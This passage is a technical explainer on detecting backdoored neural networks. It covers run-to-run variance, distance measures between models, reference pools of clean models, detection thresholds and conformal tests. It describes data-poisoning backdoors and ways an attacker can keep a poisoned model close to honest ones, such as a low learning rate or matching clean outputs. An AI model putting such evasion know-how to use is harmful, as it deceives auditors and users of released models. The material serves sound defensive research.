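By the end of training, the accuracies were close again. But when Summers and Dinneen repeated the experiment 100 times, changing a different weight each time, pairs of finished models disagreed on 10.6% of the test images on average.

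The formula for the gradient step helps to explain this. Suppose two runs use the same batches, and their weights differ by a small amount $\delta_t$ after $t$ steps. After the next step, the difference is approximately

$$\delta_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\,\delta_t + r_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate, $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which describes its curvature, and $r_t$ is any new rounding difference. In a direction where the curvature is $h$, each step multiplies the existing difference by $1 - \eta h$. If the loss curves downwards in that direction, $h$ is negative and the difference grows. It also grows if the loss curves upwards so steeply that $\eta h$ exceeds 2, because each step then overshoots.

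The growth compounds like interest. Three epochs of Summers and Dinneen's training took about 293 steps. If a difference grew by 7% at every step, it would be about 400 million times larger by the end, enough to turn a change in the tenth decimal place into one in the first. Real growth is less regular, and this calculation only holds while the difference is small.

A linear model's loss, by contrast, never curves downwards, so with a suitable learning rate no training step enlarges the difference between two runs. Summers and Dinneen found that changing one bit in a linear model changed none of its test predictions. When they added one hidden layer, the final accuracy varied with a standard deviation of 0.14 or 0.28 points, depending on the type of layer.

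Keeping the early part of training identical doesn't reduce the variation between runs much. In another experiment, Summers and Dinneen kept the runs identical for the first 50 of 500 epochs, then let one source of noise vary. The final accuracies varied nearly as much as if the noise had been there from the beginning, and the spread shrank only gradually as they delayed the noise further. An early checkpoint from the publisher therefore helps little in predicting the final weights, though it can help check the training steps soon after it.

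### Why accuracy stays the same

Two models can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes. On a test of 10,000 images, two models that are 90% accurate each make 1,000 errors. If they give the same wrong answer on 500 images, each model also gets 500 images wrong that the other gets right, so they disagree on 1,000 images.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training*, trained a CIFAR-10 classifier 60,000 times with different seeds. The average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of only 0.15 percentage points. Each test image had its own probability of being misclassified, and errors on different images were almost independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks classified one image correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of the networks would get both right. The actual figure was 21.83%.

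If $\varepsilon_i$ is the share of runs that get image $i$ wrong, and errors on the $n$ images are independent, the standard deviation of accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i)}$$

This formula predicts 0.145 points for Jordan's classifier, and the measured value was 0.149. Thousands of individual answers can vary from run to run while the average barely moves, much as the share of heads is nearly constant over thousands of coin tosses. A seed that does well on one set of images therefore does so mostly by chance. The runs that scored in the top quarter on one half of the test set were only 0.02 points better than average on the other half.

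Accuracy varies more on small groups of images than it does overall. Pham and colleagues trained a larger network on CIFAR-100 16 times with fixed seeds, and overall accuracy ranged from 77.3% to 80.2%. For camels, one of the dataset's 100 classes, the number of images classified correctly ranged from 8 to 19 out of 21.

All 16 runs behind the 2.9-point gap used the same GPU model and library versions, so the gap measures variation on one platform, although Cordeiro and colleagues cite it as a difference between platforms. It does not show how much changing platforms would add. The gap also comes from a test set of only 2,500 images, so some of it is the kind of luck that Jordan describes.

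The camel result matters for backdoor detection because triggered inputs are often a small and unusual group, and honest models may vary widely on such groups. If a suspect model does much worse than one reference model on 21 pictures, the auditor needs to see how other reference models do on the same pictures before drawing any conclusion.

Language models trained from different seeds also tend to score similarly but answer differently. The models in *PolyPythias* had between 14 million and 410 million weights. For each size, most seeds gave similar scores on multiple-choice tests, but agreement between seeds was only about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If each question had four equally popular choices, agreement of 0.5 would mean that two models gave the same answer about 62.5% of the time. These models are small by current standards, and agreement may differ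 for larger ones.

### Which sources matter most

Summers and Dinneen made the most direct comparison, by varying one source at a time while holding the others fixed. They trained 100 models for each entry in this table, which gives the average disagreement between pairs:

| What varied | Image classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights | 10.7% | 17.3% |
| Data order | 10.6% | not tested |
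| Augmentation | 10.7% | not tested |
| Dropout and similar random operations | not tested | 17.3% |
| GPU arithmetic | 10.5% | not tested |
| One bit of one initial weight | 10.6% | 17.7% |
| All the usual sources together | 10.7% | 17.4% |

Each source of variation has about the same effect, and combining them adds almost nothing. Once any difference between two runs has had time to grow, their predictions differ about as much as those of two unrelated honest runs. Zhuang and colleagues found a similar result with ResNet-50, where varying only the seeds gave 14.89% disagreement and varying only the arithmetic gave 14.68%.

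One exception is MNIST, an easy set of handwritten digits, where changing one bit produced 0.30% disagreement, about half as much as all the usual sources together. Jordan reproduced the finding that different sources cause similar amounts of variation, but found that it depends on the length of training. Studies also conflict on whether initial weights or data order matters more. Jordan lists two in which initial weights mattered more and one in which data order did.

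The ranking is clearer for distances between weights. *Optimistic Verifiable Training* compares ten pairs of models that differ in data order with ten pairs that differ in GPU type:

| Average distance between | Different data order | Different GPU type |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 133.2 | 1.1 |
| Outputs | 5.3 | 0.26 |

Changing the data order moved the weights about 120 times as far as changing the GPU type did, and the outputs about 20 times as far. This is hard to reconcile with the tie in predictions. The training task isn't named in the appendix, but one of the paper's two tasks was a single epoch of fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model already trained on a large amount of text. If the figures come from that task, the rounding differences may have had too little time to grow.

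Different initial weights probably have an even larger effect on weight distance. Two independent sets of random weights are already about $\sqrt{2}$ times their own norm apart before training, while runs that differ only in the other sources start at a distance of zero. The likely order, from largest to smallest effect on weight distance, is therefore initial weights, data order, then arithmetic. Augmentation and dropout probably belong near data order because they also change every gradient step, but none of these studies measured their separate effects on weight distance.

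Seeds also cause most of the rare failures. When Pham and colleagues let the seeds vary, 4 of 16 runs of one small digit classifier never got above 20% accuracy. With fixed seeds, its accuracy varied by at most 1.2 points. Two of the 50 *PolyPythias* runs, both at the largest model size, were outliers with sudden spikes in their training loss. An honest publisher could release such an outlier, and it would look suspicious next to a handful of ordinary reference runs.

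A network's design can affect the variation between training runs more than any choice of which noise to control. In Zhuang and colleagues' experiments, adding batch normalisation to a small image classifier cut the standard deviation of its accuracy from 0.86 to 0.30 percentage points. Removing one source of noise has a much smaller effect. A publisher who releases the seeds for a long training run but does not control the arithmetic may hardly reduce the disagreement between honestly trained models.

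## Measuring how far apart two models are

An auditor needs a distance measure that is small between two honest models and large between an honest model and a backdoored one. The measure therefore has to filter out much of the training noise without also filtering out the backdoor.

### Distances between weights

The simplest distances treat a model's weights as one long list of numbers. If $W$ and $V$ are the lists for two models with the same architecture, the Euclidean distance is

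$$\|W - V\| = \sqrt{\sum_i (W_i - V_i)^2}$$

and the cosine distance is

$$1 - \frac{W \cdot V}{\|W\|\,\|V\|}$$

The cosine distance is 0 if the lists point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. It doesn't depend on overall size, so doubling every weight in one model doesn't change it. Both distances take little compute and need no test images.

Their main weakness is that two models can have very different weights and still behave identically. Consider a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units:

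$$f(x) = v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$$

ReLU leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose two networks each compute $v_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_1 x) + v_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_2 x)$. Network A has the weights $(w_1, w_2, v_1, v_2) = (1, -1, 1, 2)$, and network B has $(-1, 1, 2, 1)$. The networks agree on every input because B is A with its hidden units swapped. For example, both output 3 for $x = 3$ and 6 for $x = -3$. Yet their weights differ by 2, −2, −1 and 1, so the Euclidean distance between them is $\sqrt{10} \approx 3.16$, which is more than the norm of either network's weights (about 2.65). The cosine distance is 0.71.

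Two models can also have similar weights but behave differently. Suppose both networks gain a third hidden unit, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x - 10)$, with an output weight of 0 in A and 1 in B. This adds little to the distance between them, and they still agree whenever $x$ is 10 or less, but at $x = 100$ their outputs differ by 90. An attacker can exploit this. In a study of outsourced training, Jia and colleagues found that a malicious server could keep its weights deceptively close to honest ones by lowering the learning rate.

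### Matching the hidden units

An auditor can partly correct for swapped units by reordering one model's hidden units to match the other's. For a layer with weights $W_\ell$ and biases $b_\ell$, reordering the units changes the weights as follows:

$$W'_\ell = P\,W_\ell, \qquad b'_\ell = P\,b_\ell, \qquad W'_{\ell+1} = W_{\ell+1}P^\top$$

Here $P$ is a permutation matrix, which reorders the units. The next layer's weights change order to match, so the outputs stay the same. *Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) calculates that ResNet-50 has about $10^{55109}$ such reorderings. The seed determines which of them a training run produces.

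Ainsworth and colleagues propose several ways to find a good match. Weight matching looks for the reordering $\pi$ that minimises $\|W - \pi(V)\|$. Finding the best reordering is NP-hard for networks with more than two layers, so their algorithm improves one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. Each step is like assigning workers to jobs, a problem with fast exact solutions. The whole search usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. Activation matching instead runs the same images through both models and pairs the units that respond most similarly.

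For the two small networks, matching reduces the distance from 3.16 to 0. It does much less for networks trained from different seeds. Ito, Yamada and Kumagai (2024), in *Analysis of Linear Mode Connectivity via Permutation-Based Weight Matching*, measured the Euclidean distance before and after weight matching:

| Network | Dataset | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG11 | CIFAR-10 | 799.5 | 746.5 | 6.6% |
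| ResNet20 | CIFAR-10 | 710.8 | 661.1 | 7.0% |
| Simple layered network | Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothes) | 121.9 | 100.0 | 17.9% |
| Simple layered network | MNIST | 81.2 | 64.8 | 20.3% |

Matching has a larger effect on behaviour than these figures suggest. Averaging the weights of two independently trained networks normally ruins their accuracy, but when Ito and colleagues matched two ResNet20s before averaging them, the averaged network was 88.8% accurate. To explain this, they compared ten networks trained from different seeds. The hidden layers had almost the same singular values but different singular vectors. Matching mainly aligns the vectors with the largest singular values, which have the most effect on the output. The other vectors remain poorly aligned and probably account for much of the remaining distance.

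Some of that distance comes from other changes that don't affect behaviour. Doubling the weight into a ReLU unit and halving the weight out of it leaves the output unchanged, so $(2, -1, 0.5, 2)$ behaves the same as network A, though no reordering can turn it back into the original. Ainsworth and colleagues note that networks can also differ in which layer computes a feature. Independently trained networks also give different answers, which shows that they learn somewhat different things.

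The remaining distance can easily hide a backdoor. If poisoning moves the weights in a direction unrelated to the training noise, the squares of the two distances add. Poisoning that moved ResNet20's weights by 100 would then increase the matched distance from 661 to only $\sqrt{661^2 + 100^2} \approx 669$. That increase is smaller than the standard deviation of 12.5 among the honest pairs in Ito and colleagues' experiment.

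Weight distances are more useful when two runs start from the same checkpoint and train only briefly, because their hidden units still correspond. Jia and colleagues found that matching the units in this case made almost no difference.

### Distances between outputs

Comparing outputs avoids the problem of reordered units, because the first score always belongs to the first class, the second score to the second class, and so on. The auditor gives both models the same input $x$ and compares their raw scores, $z_1(x)$ and $z_2(x)$:

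$$d(x) = 1 - \frac{z_1(x) \cdot z_2(x)}{\|z_1(x)\|\,\|z_2(x)\|}$$

This cosine distance ignores differences in overall confidence, since doubling all of one model's scores doesn't change it. It can also include differences that don't affect the class probabilities. For example, scores of $(2, 0)$ and $(3, 1)$ give the same probabilities, but their cosine distance is 0.05. A wrong guess about the loss function could shift the scores in this way.

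Berta and colleagues also tested four alternatives. In the formulas, $p$ and $q$ are the two models' lists of class probabilities.

| Distance on one input | Formula | Limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine distance of probabilities | $1 - \frac{p \cdot q}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert q\rVert}$ | Barely registers changes among unlikely classes |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | $\sum_i p_i \log(p_i/q_i)$ | Depends on which model comes first |
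| Cross-entropy | $-\sum_i p_i \log q_i$ | Above zero even for identical models, unless they are completely certain |
| Label difference | 1 if the top classes differ, otherwise 0 | Misses any change that leaves the top class in place |

The auditor then has to combine the distances for individual inputs into one number. Suppose two models differ by 0.01 on each of 99 images and by 0.9 on one image that happens to resemble the trigger. The median is 0.01, the same as without the unusual image. The average rises only to 0.019, but the standard deviation rises from 0 to 0.089. The maximum rises more, but it depends entirely on one image, which could be an ordinary picture that is also difficult for honestly trained models. Berta and colleagues found that the standard deviation of the raw-score cosine distance was the most dependable combination overall.

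### Comparing activations with CKA

Models with similar outputs can still process their inputs differently. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) therefore recommends comparing both outputs and activations, which are the values that hidden units produce. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a widely used way to compare activations.

The auditor runs the same $n$ inputs through both models and records the activations of one layer in each. These form two tables, $X$ and $Y$, with a row for each input and a column for each hidden unit. After subtracting each column's average, the auditor calculates

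$$\mathrm{CKA}(X, Y) = \frac{\|Y^\top X\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result lies between 0 and 1, and *Knowledge distillation through geometry-aware representational alignment* (2025) turns it into a distance by using $1 - \mathrm{CKA}$.

CKA depends only on how similar each pair of inputs is within each model, as *POUR* (2025) shows, so reordering, rotating or uniformly rescaling the hidden units doesn't change it. The networks with swapped units have a CKA of 1 and a distance of 0, without matching. But *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) notes that CKA values have no intuitive meaning, so an auditor can't tell whether a distance of 0.03 is large without comparing honest models.

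CKA can also miss a feature that varies little across the inputs. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) reports that CKA failed a test of sensitivity to the principal components, the main directions in which activations vary. For example, if a layer has two uncorrelated units with variances of 100 and 1, deleting the second unit lowers the layer's CKA with the original from 1 to 0.99995. A unit that detects a yellow square would barely activate on ordinary images, so its variance would be low and deleting it would barely change CKA.

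Features that tend to occur together cause a different problem. *A better index of similarity* (Jones, 2022) gives a hypothetical example in which one network detects cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most cat pictures show both, so the two networks have similar activations even though they rely on different features. CKA would reveal the difference only if the inputs included pictures that showed just one of the two features.

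### Comparing explanations with Zest

Zest compares which parts of an input affect each model's answer. It is based on LIME, a method for explaining individual predictions (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2022, *A Zest of LIME*). The auditor first divides a reference image into segments, such as a sign, its pole and the background, and makes many copies with different segments masked out. Both models then classify all the copies.

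For each model, the auditor fits a linear formula that predicts its output from which segments are visible:

$$\hat{p}(m) = a + \sum_j c_j m_j$$

Here $m_j$ is 1 if segment $j$ is visible and 0 if it is masked, $a$ is a constant, and $c_j$ estimates how much that segment contributes to a class. The auditor repeats this for every class and reference image, then joins each model's coefficients into one list. The Zest distance is the cosine distance between the two lists.

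For example, one model might recognise a stop sign mainly by the sign itself, with coefficients of 0.6 for the sign, 0.3 for the pole and 0.1 for the background. Another might rely mostly on the background, with coefficients of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. Both label the original picture correctly, so their label difference is 0, but their Zest distance is 0.69.

Zest works across architectures, and the auditor only needs to query the models. It is also harder to fool than a comparison of outputs on the same reference images, because an attacker has to reproduce an honest model's answers on the masked copies too. But masking an image doesn't add a trigger such as a yellow square, so Zest can only detect a patch backdoor if planting it also changed how the model handles ordinary images. *GLIME*, by Tan, Tian and Li, notes that LIME's explanations vary with the random seed and can fit the model's behaviour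 poorly. Using the same masks for every model removes one source of this variation. Zest applies only to classifiers, so a model that generates text would need a different distance.

### Choosing the inputs

Any distance based on behaviour depends on the inputs used to measure it. Two models can agree on all 10,000 images in a test set and differ only on images with a trigger, such as a yellow square. The auditor could then say with 95% confidence that the models disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 images like those in the test set, but that figure doesn't cover images with the trigger. If the two models gave identical scores on every test image, using a different distance formula won't reveal the difference.

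Independently trained models rarely agree this closely, but an attacker can aim for it. Berta and colleagues simulated an attacker who trains a poisoned model to reproduce a clean model's raw scores on ordinary images. They compared models using five sets of inputs:

| Inputs | How the auditor gets them | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training images | From the published dataset | The models have already learned the answers, which may hide differences |
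| Test images | From the held-out part of the dataset | Unlikely to include the trigger |
| Perturbed images | By changing test images to increase a model's error | Stay close to ordinary images |
| Random noise | By choosing every pixel at random | Looks nothing like a natural trigger |
| Generated images | By searching for unusual images that the suspect model assigns to a known class | Depends on the search finding something related to the backdoor |

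Each perturbed image took ten steps to make. Each step changed every pixel by 0.01, on a scale from 0 to 1, in whichever direction increased the model's error, so no pixel changed by more than 0.1 in total. Test images and perturbed images usually worked better than training images or noise, but generated images worked best when the attacker was trying to hide the backdoor.

The inputs can also be too sensitive to training noise. Some methods for detecting stolen models use points close to the boundary between two classes. Berta and colleagues rejected one of these methods because changing only the starting weights moves the boundaries a lot, which would make honestly trained models look very different.

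The auditor may not have to find the exact trigger. Many of Berta and colleagues' poisoned models also assigned a disproportionate share of images to the poisoned class when the images were unrelated to the backdoor and belonged to none of the model's classes. Clean models also assigned such images to some classes more often than others, so a strong skew toward one class is suspicious only if the reference models lack it.

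### Generating inputs from the suspect model

Berta and colleagues' method looks for images that the suspect model confidently assigns to a class but that are unlike the training images of that class. For the class "horse", it works as follows:

1. Choose a training image of a horse, run it through the suspect model, and record $h$, the activations in the layer just before the raw scores.

2. Search for another list of activations, $h^*$, that the final layer still classifies as a horse but that points in a different direction from $h$. The search minimises

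$$\gamma \cos(h, \hat{h}) - p_{\text{horse}}(\hat{h})$$

over all candidate lists $\hat{h}$. Here $\cos$ is the cosine similarity (1 minus the cosine distance), $p_{\text{horse}}$ is the probability of "horse", and $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two aims. Berta and colleagues used 0.1, which gives more weight to the class.

3. Find an image that produces these activations. A small image-generating network creates a picture $x$, and 1,000 training steps adjust the generator to maximise

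$$\gamma \cos(h(x), h^*) + p_{\text{horse}}(x)$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of activations that $x$ produces in the suspect model. The suspect model's own weights stay fixed.

4. Keep the image if the suspect model gives "horse" a probability of at least 0.5. Otherwise, start again with another training image.

The auditor repeats this until there are ten images for each class, then compares the suspect and reference models' outputs on the whole set.

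In one of Berta and colleagues' examples, the attacker had trained a model to classify fruit and vegetables as horses. The images generated for "horse" looked like fruit, although the search used no information about the backdoor. Clean models would not normally classify such images as horses, so their outputs differ sharply from the suspect's. The images looked less like fruit when the backdoor was harder to activate. Using a generator helps keep the images realistic. Detection was usually worse when Berta and colleagues adjusted the pixels directly or combined the two searches into one.

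Generated images can make honestly trained models look different too. In *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022) trained two ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their starting weights. On ordinary images, the CKA between them was 0.967. The researchers then started from random pixels and generated images that produced nearly the same activations in one network as real images did. The two networks gave the same label to only 52% of the images generated from the first network and 35% of those generated from the second. With adversarial training, agreement rose to about 90% for both sets of images.

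An auditor therefore needs to know how much honest models differ on generated images. The auditor can estimate this by treating each reference model as the suspect in turn, generating images from it, and comparing it with the others. The auditor should also avoid choosing images that maximise the difference between the suspect and a particular reference model. Nanda and colleagues generated images so that one network would represent them the same way as real images and a second network would represent them as differently as possible. The CKA between the second network's representations of the real and generated images fell below 0.1, even with adversarial training, although neither network had a backdoor.

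### Choosing a distance

The best distance measure depends on whether the reference runs can start from the publisher's own weights, which usually requires a checkpoint saved before the end of training.

| Distance | Access needed | Final checkpoint only, different starting weights | Saved checkpoints, same starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Euclidean or cosine distance between weights | Weights of models with the same architecture | Poor, because seed differences dominate | Useful as a quick check, but a low learning rate can hide tampering |
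| Weight distance after matching units | Weights of models with the same architecture | Slightly better, but most of the distance remains | Little benefit, because the units already correspond |
| Cosine distance between outputs | Raw scores for chosen inputs | A good first choice, with both test images and generated images | Useful, but an attacker can try to match the outputs |
| CKA | Activations, normally obtained by running the weights | Useful as a second check, but can miss rarely active features | Useful, because it doesn't depend directly on the weights |
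| Zest | Answers to masked inputs, from a classifier | Possible, but needs honest models for calibration | A good choice, because it is harder to fool than a simple output comparison |

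## Training a pool of clean models and setting a threshold

Once the auditor has chosen a distance, the next step is to train a reference pool and judge the suspect model against it:

1. Train $m$ clean models with the declared dataset and recipe, using a new seed each time.
2. If the budget allows, train some more models and plant backdoors in them.
3. Score every model by its median distance to the clean ones.
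4. Use the scores in the pool to choose a threshold.
5. Score the suspect model in the same way, and flag it if its score is above the threshold.

If $d$ is the distance and $W_1, \dots, W_m$ are the clean models, the score of a model $W$ is

$$s(W) = \operatorname{median}\{\,d(W, W_i) : W_i \neq W\,\}$$

Taking the median means that one odd reference run has little effect on the other scores.

Berta and colleagues tested this procedure in their mystery-shopping study. They assumed that the auditor knows the complete training recipe, so their results are close to the best that someone auditing a publicly downloaded model could expect.

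### The Szeged experiments

Each pool had 14 clean and 14 poisoned models. The clean models differed only in the seeds for the starting weights and the data order. Most of the models were ResNet-18 networks, a smaller version of ResNet-50, trained on CIFAR-10 or Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

To poison a CIFAR-10 model, the researchers picked a target class at random and added unrelated images to it, such as all the fruit and vegetables in CIFAR-100. For Imagenette, they added a class from the rest of ImageNet. The trigger was therefore a kind of natural image from outside the original task. They excluded the kind that a clean model was already most likely to put in the target class, because it came close to being a backdoor without any poisoning. The average attack success rate was about 90% on both datasets, and the poisoned models were as accurate on ordinary images as the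 clean ones.

In most experiments, the researchers poisoned a single class, which they expected to be the hardest case. When they poisoned all ten CIFAR-10 classes at once, the procedure classified every model correctly with every set of comparison inputs except random noise.

### Choosing the threshold with Youden's J

Berta and colleagues chose the threshold that best separated the clean and poisoned models in the pool, as measured by Youden's J:

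$$J = \mathrm{TPR} + \mathrm{TNR} - 1$$

TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of poisoned models that the test flags, and TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of clean models that it passes. Perfect classification gives 1 and guessing gives 0. With 14 models of each kind, every mistake lowers J by 1/14, or about 0.07:

| J | Mistakes among 28 models |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.93 | 1 |
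| 0.86 | 2 |
| 0.79 | 3 |
| 0.71 | 4 |
| 0.50 | 7 |
| 0.36 | 9 |
| 0.00 | 14 |

A J of 0.86 could mean two missed backdoors, two false alarms or one of each. An auditor who considers a false alarm worse than a missed backdoor can use a different measure to set the threshold.

Suppose the clean models score between 0.08 and 0.12 and the poisoned ones between 0.16 and 0.30. Any threshold between 0.12 and 0.16 gives a J of 1, and Berta and colleagues would take the midpoint, 0.14. A suspect model that scored 0.13 would pass, even though every clean model in the pool scored lower.

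To estimate how well the procedure works on new models, they removed one model at a time from the pool, set the threshold using the other 27, and then judged the removed model.

### Results by dataset, architecture and training method

These results use the standard deviation of the raw-score cosine distance. The last column gives the highest J among the five sets of comparison inputs.

| Dataset and network | Training | J with test images | Highest J |
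|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial, weaker | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | Adversarial, stronger | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | Adversarial, weaker | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imagenette, ResNet-18 | Adversarial, stronger | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds), ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.43 | 0.79 |
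| VGGFace2 (100 people's faces), ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| CIFAR-10, ConvNeXt | Ordinary | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, vision transformer | Ordinary | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Adversarial training removed both mistakes in three of the four ResNet-18 comparisons, but only an auditor who orders a model can ask for it. For a public download, the rows for ordinary training are usually the relevant ones. In those rows, J with test images ranges from 0.43 to 1.00, and the two lowest values come from distinguishing dog breeds and recognising 100 people. Berta and colleagues didn't test a task with nearly as many classes as ImageNet's 1,000, so it's unclear how well the procedure would work on the ResNet-50 file.

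The last column is somewhat optimistic, because it shows the best of five results for the same models. The best inputs varied by dataset. Training images worked best for faces, while generated images gave a J of 0.07 and random noise gave −0.43, which is worse than guessing. The researchers chose their distance after trying 100 combinations of inputs, formulas and ways of combining them, partly on the same pools. An auditor can tune a test this way too, but should then measure its error rate on new models.

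With only 28 models per pool, small differences in J mean little. Berta and colleagues calculate that the 95% lower confidence limit for J is 0.80 even when all 28 classifications are correct, and 0.58 when 26 are. Similarly, if a test passes all 14 clean models, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 19%, because a test with that rate would pass all 14 about 5% of the time ($0.81^{14} \approx 0.05$).

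### Comparison with other detectors

Other detectors did much worse on these backdoors. For ordinary training, the results were:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | Imagenette |
|---|---|---|
| Reference pool with test images | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Reference pool with the ModelDiff distance | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| SCALE-UP, best result | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| K-Arm | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| SODA | 0.07 | not reported |
| DFTND | 0.00 | not reported |

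Berta and colleagues used ModelDiff, a distance designed for detecting stolen models, in their procedure. K-Arm searches for a small trigger, which a semantic backdoor doesn't have. DFTND classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean; the highest score was 14.22, and the threshold was 100. SODA, which was designed for semantic backdoors, did better with the stronger adversarial training, where its J was 0.64.

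The comparison gives the reference pool an advantage, because most of the other detectors target a different kind of backdoor and none had a set of clean models trained with the right recipe. The results support training a pool when the auditor has the data and the recipe, but they don't show that a pool would beat K-Arm at detecting a backdoor triggered by a yellow square.

### A more varied set of backdoors

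A trainer who knows how the test works can make a backdoor harder to detect. Berta and colleagues therefore also ran the test on a diverse set of 25 clean and 25 poisoned Imagenette models, 15 of which came from such trainers. They used the weaker form of adversarial training throughout.

With generated images, J averaged 0.68 for a reference pool of 28 models and 0.72 for a pool of 180. These values correspond to eight and seven mistakes among the 50 models. With test images, J averaged only 0.39 for the smaller pool and 0.48 for the larger one.

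Increasing the pool more than sixfold therefore prevented about one mistake in 50. In another experiment, on the simpler backdoors, the researchers drew random pools of 2 to 40 models of each kind. Adding models helped noticeably only when the pool was small.

### Cost and false alarms from undertraining

Berta and colleagues estimate that their method takes roughly a hundred times as much computation as training one model. The pool accounts for a factor of 28. The weaker adversarial training takes three steps to perturb each batch before the model learns from it, so it needs about four times as much computation as ordinary training. Together, these give a factor of about $28 \times 4 = 112$.

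A consumer authority can reuse one pool for many tests, because it can send the same task to one company after another as long as the task stays secret. An auditor of publicly downloadable models needs a new pool for each combination of architecture, dataset and training recipe.

The researchers also warn that things other than poisoning can increase the distance. If a company saved money by training for fewer epochs than agreed, the test could easily flag its model. They don't necessarily count this as a flaw in the test, because the customer has received something worse than it ordered. If the model is a public download, its publisher may never have stated a number of epochs, and such a flag could be a false alarm.

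### Learning a detector from a larger pool

With enough clean and backdoored models, an auditor can train a classifier to tell them apart, without choosing a distance measure in advance. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (2019), an early example, trains a detector on clean and backdoored models that the defender has trained, and also learns which inputs to compare them on. A simpler version uses only clean models.

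This approach usually takes far more models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reviews TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that ran a long series of backdoor-detection contests. It lists between 120 and 288 training models for each of seven rounds. The simpler models took 5 to 10 hours each on an A100, a data-centre GPU, so 288 of them would take 1,440 to 2,880 GPU-hours.

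A classifier trained on model weights can detect poisoned models even when the models have different seeds. One TrojAI team sorted the numbers within each block of weights by size, so that the order of the hidden units no longer mattered, and trained a linear classifier on the result. They measured AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Sorting raised the AUC from 0.71 to 1.0 for ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from random starting weights, and from 0.44 to 0.90 for vision transformers that classify traffic signs. Each task had 250 labelled models, half of them poisoned.

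A detector trained like this may not work on models from other sources. When Reese and colleagues tested detectors from three TrojAI image rounds on models from all three, many did well on models from their own round but poorly on the rest. If an auditor plants only yellow squares in the poisoned models, the detector may miss other triggers. The Szeged procedure depends less on the poisoned models because it uses them only to set one threshold.

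*Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026) describes a detector for fine-tuned language models that builds a profile of how backdoor training changes the weights. Its detection result rose from about 0.28 with one or two backdoored reference runs to 0.35 with eight and 0.72 with 24. The detector probably needs that many examples because it has to learn what the attack looks like.

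### What the size of the pool allows

A threshold based on Youden's J has no guaranteed false-alarm rate. An auditor can get a guaranteed rate from the clean models alone by ranking the suspect model among them.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability. In *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026) explain this as symmetry between the reference observations and the new one, with none in a special position. If the publisher followed the declared recipe honestly, the suspect is one more run of that recipe, and only chance determines its rank. But if the publisher released the best of ten runs and the auditor kept every run, the models are no longer exchangeable.

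The auditor must also score all the models in the same way. According to *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025), the guarantee requires a score that treats the data symmetrically. The Szeged score is slightly asymmetric because it compares the suspect with $m$ clean models but each clean model with only $m - 1$. The auditor can fix this by comparing each of the $m + 1$ models with the other $m$ and, if the inputs include generated images, by generating them from each model.

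Let $S^*$ be the suspect's score and $S_1, \dots, S_m$ the scores of the clean models. The p-value is the suspect's rank, counting from the most distant model, divided by the number of models:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{i : S_i \ge S^*\}}{m + 1}$$

If the suspect model is clean and there are no ties, each of the $m + 1$ ranks is equally likely. The chance that it ranks first is $1/(m+1)$, which is also the smallest possible p-value. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) shows that p-values of this kind take the values $1/(m+1), 2/(m+1), \dots, 1$ with equal probability.

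The table gives the smallest possible p-value for several pool sizes. The last column assumes 60 GPU-hours per run, which is how long the shortest ResNet-50 recipe takes in Wightman and colleagues' study.

| Clean reference runs | Smallest p-value | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0.067 | 840 |
| 19 | 0.05 | 1,140 |
| 99 | 0.01 | 5,940 |
| 999 | 0.001 | 59,940 |

A Szeged pool has 14 clean models, so the smallest p-value a rank test can give is 1/15, or about 0.067, which is above the usual 5% level. A suspect model just beyond the clean ones gets this same p-value as one a hundred times farther away.

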